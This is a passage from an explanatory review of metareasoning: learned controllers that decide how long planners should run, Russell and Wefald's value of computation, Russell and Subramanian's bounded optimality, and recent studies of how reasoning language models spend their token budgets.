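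Researchers soon applied the same approach to other decisions about computation. *Adaptive Rollout Length for Model-Based RL Using Model-Free Deep RL* (2022) uses it to adjust how many steps ahead a learning agent simulates with its model of the world. *Selecting the Partial State Abstractions of MDPs* (Nashed, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) uses it to choose how to simplify a large decision problem before solving it.

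### When the quality is unknown

All these controllers need a value for the solution quality q, because each reward is a change in U(q, t). A route planner can simply measure its current route. Measuring quality is harder when actions have uncertain outcomes, such as when a vehicle sometimes fails to accelerate. The planner then produces a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, whose quality is its expected cost over many possible journeys. Many planners have only a rough estimate of this cost while they run.

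Budd and colleagues (2024) removed plan quality from the controller's state. The state instead contains features of the planner, such as the number of steps it has simulated, and facts about the problem, such as the vehicle's top speed, the chance that an action fails and the penalty for planning. The controller receives a fixed penalty for each planning step. When it stops, it also receives the expected penalty for carrying out the plan, which the training program estimates by simulating the plan many times. The controller thus learns to infer a plan's likely quality from the features in its state. Budd and colleagues took the tuning method from Bhatia and colleagues and based their training algorithm on the same paper.

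They tested the controller on 1,000 new problems in each of two simulated settings. In one, a vehicle looks for treasure on the sea floor, where deeper treasure tends to be worth more. In the other, a car has to get round a race track. Two rival controllers kept the older reward and used an estimate of quality. One took the midpoint between the planner's upper and lower bounds on cost, which was so inaccurate early on that the controller tended to stop too soon on the treasure problems. The other evaluated the current plan properly at every check. This increased the computation needed for planning by 50 to 100 percent, and the controller learned to always stop very early.

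The new controller had significantly lower total costs than both rivals in both settings. It also beat versions of itself that lacked tuning, the facts about the problem, or the planner's features, although removing the planner's features made no significant difference on the race track. On the treasure problems, it stopped earlier when the cost of planning was high and chose settings that produced a rough plan faster.

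### Choosing where to plan

In the work described so far, the system plans once and then acts. The robot in Budd and colleagues' 2026 paper can alternate between planning and acting. At each step, the controller either runs the planner for a fixed time with chosen settings or has the robot take the next action in the current plan. The state now includes the robot's position, which affects the cost of planning. The paper extends the 2024 controller, which Budd and colleagues say builds on Bhatia and colleagues' framework.

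They trained a deep Q-network on 10,000 generated problems in each of two settings and tested it on 1,000 others. In the first setting, a car could head for either of two finish lines, but an obstacle might block the nearer one, and the car could find out only by getting there. It is sensible to make a simple plan for the nearer line first and work out the longer route only if it is needed. In the second setting, a robot crossed a radioactive area and absorbed radiation both while planning and while moving.

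The table shows each alternative's average excess cost as a multiple of the new controller's. Excess cost is the cost beyond what an optimal policy would incur if it needed no planning time.

| Controller | Possible obstacle | Radioactive area |
|---|---|---|
| New controller | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Myopic controller (Lin and colleagues, 2015) | 1.37 | 2.4 |
| 2024 controller, plans only at the start | 1.30 | 2.9 |

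On the obstacle problems, the best fixed ratio of planning to acting had 1.51 times the new controller's excess cost. In the radioactive area, the myopic 2024 controller did not do significantly better than the best fixed ratio. It could judge how long to plan at the starting point, but it could not wait for a safer place because it did not take into account that planning would have a lower cost further on. In one run, the new controller planned for four steps at the start, moved to a spot with little radiation and planned for longer there. It then planned only once more on a journey of 80 steps.

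Without tuning, the new controller did 18 percent worse on the obstacle problems. It did about the same in the radioactive area, where nearly all the benefit came from looking ahead.

Budd and colleagues also bound the added cost when the controller's features omit information. Suppose the features make some situations look identical, and the true value of any action differs by at most ε between those situations. If a single step costs at most C and a run takes at most H steps on average, the best policy based on the features costs at most 2εCH² more than the best policy with full information. This bound is loose. A run's expected cost can't exceed CH, so for H = 100 the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.005. They acknowledge that ε is hard to estimate. The evidence that the features are good enough comes from the experiments.

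The controller still needs training problems that resemble those it will face. Performance profiles had the same requirement, which made them unreliable when conditions changed. The controller also cannot change the route. If the planner's route passes only through contaminated ground, the controller cannot send the robot to a clean spot nearby to think. Budd and colleagues note that merging the controller with the planner could solve this, but the controller could then no longer be combined with an arbitrary planner.

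## How does the work relate to Stuart Russell's account of bounded rationality?

Classical decision theory tells an agent to take the action with the highest expected utility, but ignores the time and computation needed to find it. The economist Herbert Simon objected that people and firms have limited time and ability to deliberate. He studied agents that stop searching once they find an option above a preset "aspiration level". In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good used the term "type II rationality" for maximizing expected utility while accounting for the time and effort of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian recount this history in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They credit Simon's work with describing how real agents behave, but find that it offers no general method for designing agents.

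### Computations as actions

In the late 1980s Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Eric Wefald turned the idea into a working procedure. Later papers usually cite their *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991) for it. They treated each step of computation as an action that takes time and has an expected benefit. The benefit comes only from how the computation affects what the agent does, so a computation that cannot change the agent's choice has no value.

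Suppose a game program rates its best move at 10 and another move at 8. One more search step would revise the second rating to 11 or 5, with equal probability. At 11 the program would switch moves and gain 1 point, and at 5 it would keep its first choice. The step therefore has an expected benefit of 0.5 and is worth taking if it costs less than that. If the step could raise the second rating only to 9.5, its benefit would be zero. For any move other than the current best, the general formula is

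expected benefit = ∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, taken over x > α,

where α is the rating of the best move and p is the probability density of the other move's revised rating.

The program repeatedly takes the step with the highest net value, which is its benefit minus its cost. It stops when no step has a positive net value, then plays the move that looks best. Russell tested a version on the board game Othello in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990). The opponent used alpha-beta search, a standard method that explores to a fixed depth and skips moves that cannot affect its choice. Against a search six moves deep, Russell's program won six of eight games and generated about 76,000 positions, compared with its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games is a small sample, and the position counts don't include the time spent estimating each step's value.

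To reduce the computation needed for those estimates, Russell and Wefald valued each step as if it were the last before the program had to act. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), they showed that this single-step assumption is untenable in general, although their Othello program played well with it. Hay, Russell and colleagues call the resulting rule the myopic policy in *Selecting Computations* (2012). They explain that it tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change which action looks best. If the second-ranked move needs two favourable results in a row to overtake the first, a single step never looks worthwhile. The myopic condition in Svegliato and colleagues' 2018 paper makes the same simplification for an anytime algorithm.

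Hay and colleagues proved that the myopic policy never computes when the optimal policy would stop, provided that the probabilities are correct and each computation has a fixed cost. It can err only by stopping too early. They also showed that the total cost of an optimal agent's computations can exceed the value of the decision. In their example, one action succeeds half the time and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the second action at a fixed cost. After equal numbers of simulated successes and failures, it knows no more than it did at the start. If simulating was worthwhile then, it is worthwhile again, however many simulations the agent has already run. Long runs are rare, because the average number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If perfect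 information is worth 0.2 and a simulation costs 0.01, the average is at most 20.

Hay and colleagues wrote the problem as a Markov decision process in which each computation carries a fixed penalty and stopping yields the expected value of the best action. *Learning to select computations* (2017) also treats metareasoning as solving such a process, and proposes to learn the solution. The 2020 method for stopping anytime algorithms has the same structure but a much smaller set of choices. Its controller can only give the planner another interval or stop it, while Russell and Wefald's program decides which move to examine next. Bhatia and colleagues' tuning method lies between the two, since changing the weight in A* changes which node the search explores next.

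### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four properties that a designer might want an agent to have.

| Standard | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | At every moment, take the action with the highest expected utility | Choosing takes time, so no agent can do this outside trivial environments |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually return the action that was best when deliberation began | The answer may come far too late |
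| Metalevel rationality | For each decision, carry out the best combination of computations and action | Finding that combination may be harder than the original problem |
| Bounded optimality | Run the program that performs best on the given machine in the given environment | Designers have to search through possible programs |

A calculatively rational chess program eventually finds the right move but, in Russell and Subramanian's example, may take 10^50 times too long. Metalevel rationality, their reading of Good's type II rationality, takes into account the time spent on the computations that lead to the move, but not the time spent choosing those computations.

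The omission can change which of two programs looks better. In the invented run with U = 100q − e^(0.5t), the best stopping point was second 5, with a utility of 73.8. If working out this stopping point delays the planner by one second, the robot gets the same path at second 6. The time penalty e^(0.5t) is then 20.1 instead of 12.2, and the utility is 65.9. A crude program that always stops at second 4 gets 72.6, so it leaves the robot better off, even though stopping then is a mistake by the metalevel standard.

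Bounded optimality compares the programs themselves. If L is the set of programs that machine M can run, and V is the expected utility of running program l on M in environment E, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L.

Russell and Subramanian take the set of programs L to be finite, so a best program always exists, and an agent can achieve bounded optimality by running it. They prefer bounded optimality for this reason, and because "it is over programs that designers have control". A shortcut that gives a poor result on one decision can still belong to the best program if it saves enough time on others. They compare judging programs instead of single decisions to the move in ethics from judging acts to judging rules, though philosophers made that move for other reasons. They showed how to construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines,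 and illustrated the method with an automated mail-sorting facility.

In 2008 Zilberstein proposed calling an agent boundedly rational when its metareasoning is optimal. This standard is narrower than bounded optimality because it excludes the choice of planner. A robot with a mediocre planner could meet it by controlling that planner as well as possible.

### Where Svegliato's methods fit

Neither the 2018 nor the 2020 paper evaluates its method by Russell and Subramanian's standards, but the definitions allow a comparison. Both methods, and the later tuning method, take the planner as given and decide how to run it, so they are closest to metalevel rationality and to Zilberstein's definition. The 2020 optimality theorem is of this type because it does not count the work of finding or running the policy.

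The learned controllers come closer to bounded optimality because of how they are trained. Training one policy to do well across thousands of problems resembles searching for the best program in a restricted class, where every program contains the same planner and differs only in its stopping rule. Allowing the controller to change settings enlarges the class. The class is still far smaller than the set of all programs the machine could run, which would include different planners, and training may not find the best program in the class. Working with a limited class has precedents. Russell and Subramanian describe work that Russell and Zilberstein published in 1991 as optimizing over a well-defined set of agent designs, and they discuss learning bounded-optimal configurations from experience.

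Bounded optimality concerns how well a program performs, and a program can perform well without a proof that it is optimal. No theorem shows that the 2018 curve fit is optimal, and no procedure searched for the best predictor, but in the 2018 tests the curve fit did better than Hansen and Zilberstein's provably optimal policy. A proof of optimality at the meta level is therefore of little use in deciding which program to install unless its assumptions hold on the actual machine.

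### Deciding how long to decide

Thinking about the problem takes time, and so does thinking about how long to think. A system could add a third level to control the second, but that level would need controlling as well, which is known as the regress problem.

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), Lin, Kolobov and colleagues analysed metareasoning for agents that repeatedly choose between planning and acting, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. They represented the planner as a Turing machine, a formal model of a computer, and defined a decision problem whose states combine the agent's situation with the planner's internal configuration. They proved that solving this problem exactly takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to completion.

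The proof of this result shows why the exact solution is of little use. Its method runs the planner to the end, records every configuration on the way, and then works out when the agent should have planned and when it should have acted. By then, the original problem may already be solved. The extra computation takes time from planning, and deciding how to divide the agent's time between the two starts the regress. If the agent does not know in advance how the planner will progress, it also faces a reinforcement learning problem, which Lin and colleagues considered unworkable in practice. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm had already proved hardness results for three settings that they expected most real metareasoning systems to include.

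Lin and colleagues got around this problem by predicting the planner's progress with little computation and looking one step ahead. Their planner maintains upper and lower bounds on cost, and the controller uses changes in these bounds to estimate what another round of planning would gain, without any training data. Svegliato and colleagues' 2018 method also predicts the rest of a run from its progress so far, and its curve fit and stopping test take little computation.

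The learned controllers do most of their computation during training. After that, each check only compares the stored or computed values of the available actions. Lin and colleagues thought the reinforcement learning problem was unworkable for a single task, but it becomes manageable here because the controller learns across many tasks. The training is therefore worthwhile if enough similar problems follow.

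In both cases the regress ends with the designer, who chooses the form of the curve, the interval between checks and the amount of training. The system never deliberates about those choices, but they affect its performance, and bounded optimality takes them into account because they are part of the program. The experiments counted little of the controller's own computing time, since Svegliato and colleagues ran the planner and the controller as parallel processes in 2020, as in 2018. On a robot with one busy processor, the two would compete for time, and even a controller that needs little computation would slow the planner.

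### Links between the researchers

Zilberstein and Russell wrote several papers together in the 1990s, including work on dividing time among the sensing and planning components of a larger system. Svegliato and colleagues cite Zilberstein and Russell's 1995 paper on approximate reasoning as an earlier example of monitoring an algorithm while it runs, and they cite Russell and Wefald for terminology. Svegliato and Zilberstein begin the abstract of their 2018 workshop paper by placing metareasoning within "computational approaches to bounded rationality".

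These ideas came from Eric Horvitz, one of Lin's co-authors, as well as from Russell. The 2018 paper credits Horvitz with the stopping rule based on the value of computation and with the earlier division of utility into two parts. It doesn't cite Lin and colleagues, even though the methods are similar, but the 2020 paper does.

Svegliato and Russell later worked together on metareasoning. In 2022, when Svegliato was at Berkeley, they wrote the paper on state abstractions with Samer Nashed, Abhinav Bhatia and Zilberstein. An abstraction groups similar states of a decision problem, which makes the problem quicker to solve but the resulting policy less accurate. Nashed and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to train a controller that chooses among abstractions while the system operates. The controller takes as input quickly computed summaries of the problem's rewards and of the connections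 between its states, and it is trained to maximize time-dependent utility, as in the anytime work. It outperformed several baselines and a strong hand-designed rule on a standard benchmark.

### Language models that choose how long to reason

A reasoning language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it too has to stop at some point. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models divide their effort sensibly by giving seven of them, two from the DeepSeek-V4 family and five smaller open-weight ones, mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each question had a visible point value, and all the questions on an exam shared one budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given (the average correlation between position and solving order was 0.68). Later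 questions received fewer tokens, and the correlation between position and tokens strengthened from −0.17 on the shortest exams to −0.48 on the longest. Point values had almost no effect on effort (0.00 to 0.11). On one set of ten-question exams, 32 percent of the reasoning went to questions that the same model had failed even when it could use up to 40,960 tokens on each one alone. Telling the open-weight models to plan their allocation raised the share of questions they seriously attempted on the longest exams from 40 to 54 percent, but they still largely followed the given order. Tokens used on one question are unavailable for the rest, so a good stopping rule would have to compare questions as well as monitor progress on the current one. Fan and colleagues cite Russell and Wefald for the idea of treating computation as a decision, but do not cite Svegliato.

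Zhang (2026), in a September position paper in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, asks when a model should start computing if its input arrives gradually, as in speech. Starting early leaves more time before the deadline but means working with incomplete information. In one invented example, a system has to count something in four blocks of text and answer within half a second of the end of the input. If the question comes first, a targeted count meets the deadline and takes 1.25 seconds of processing. If the question comes last, the same count misses the deadline by 0.75 seconds. Building a general index as the text arrives meets the deadline in both cases but takes 3.25 seconds of processing. Zhang traces the problem to Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, Zilberstein's work on anytime algorithms, and Russell and Wefald's metareasoning, but does not mention Svegliato's papers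 in that account.
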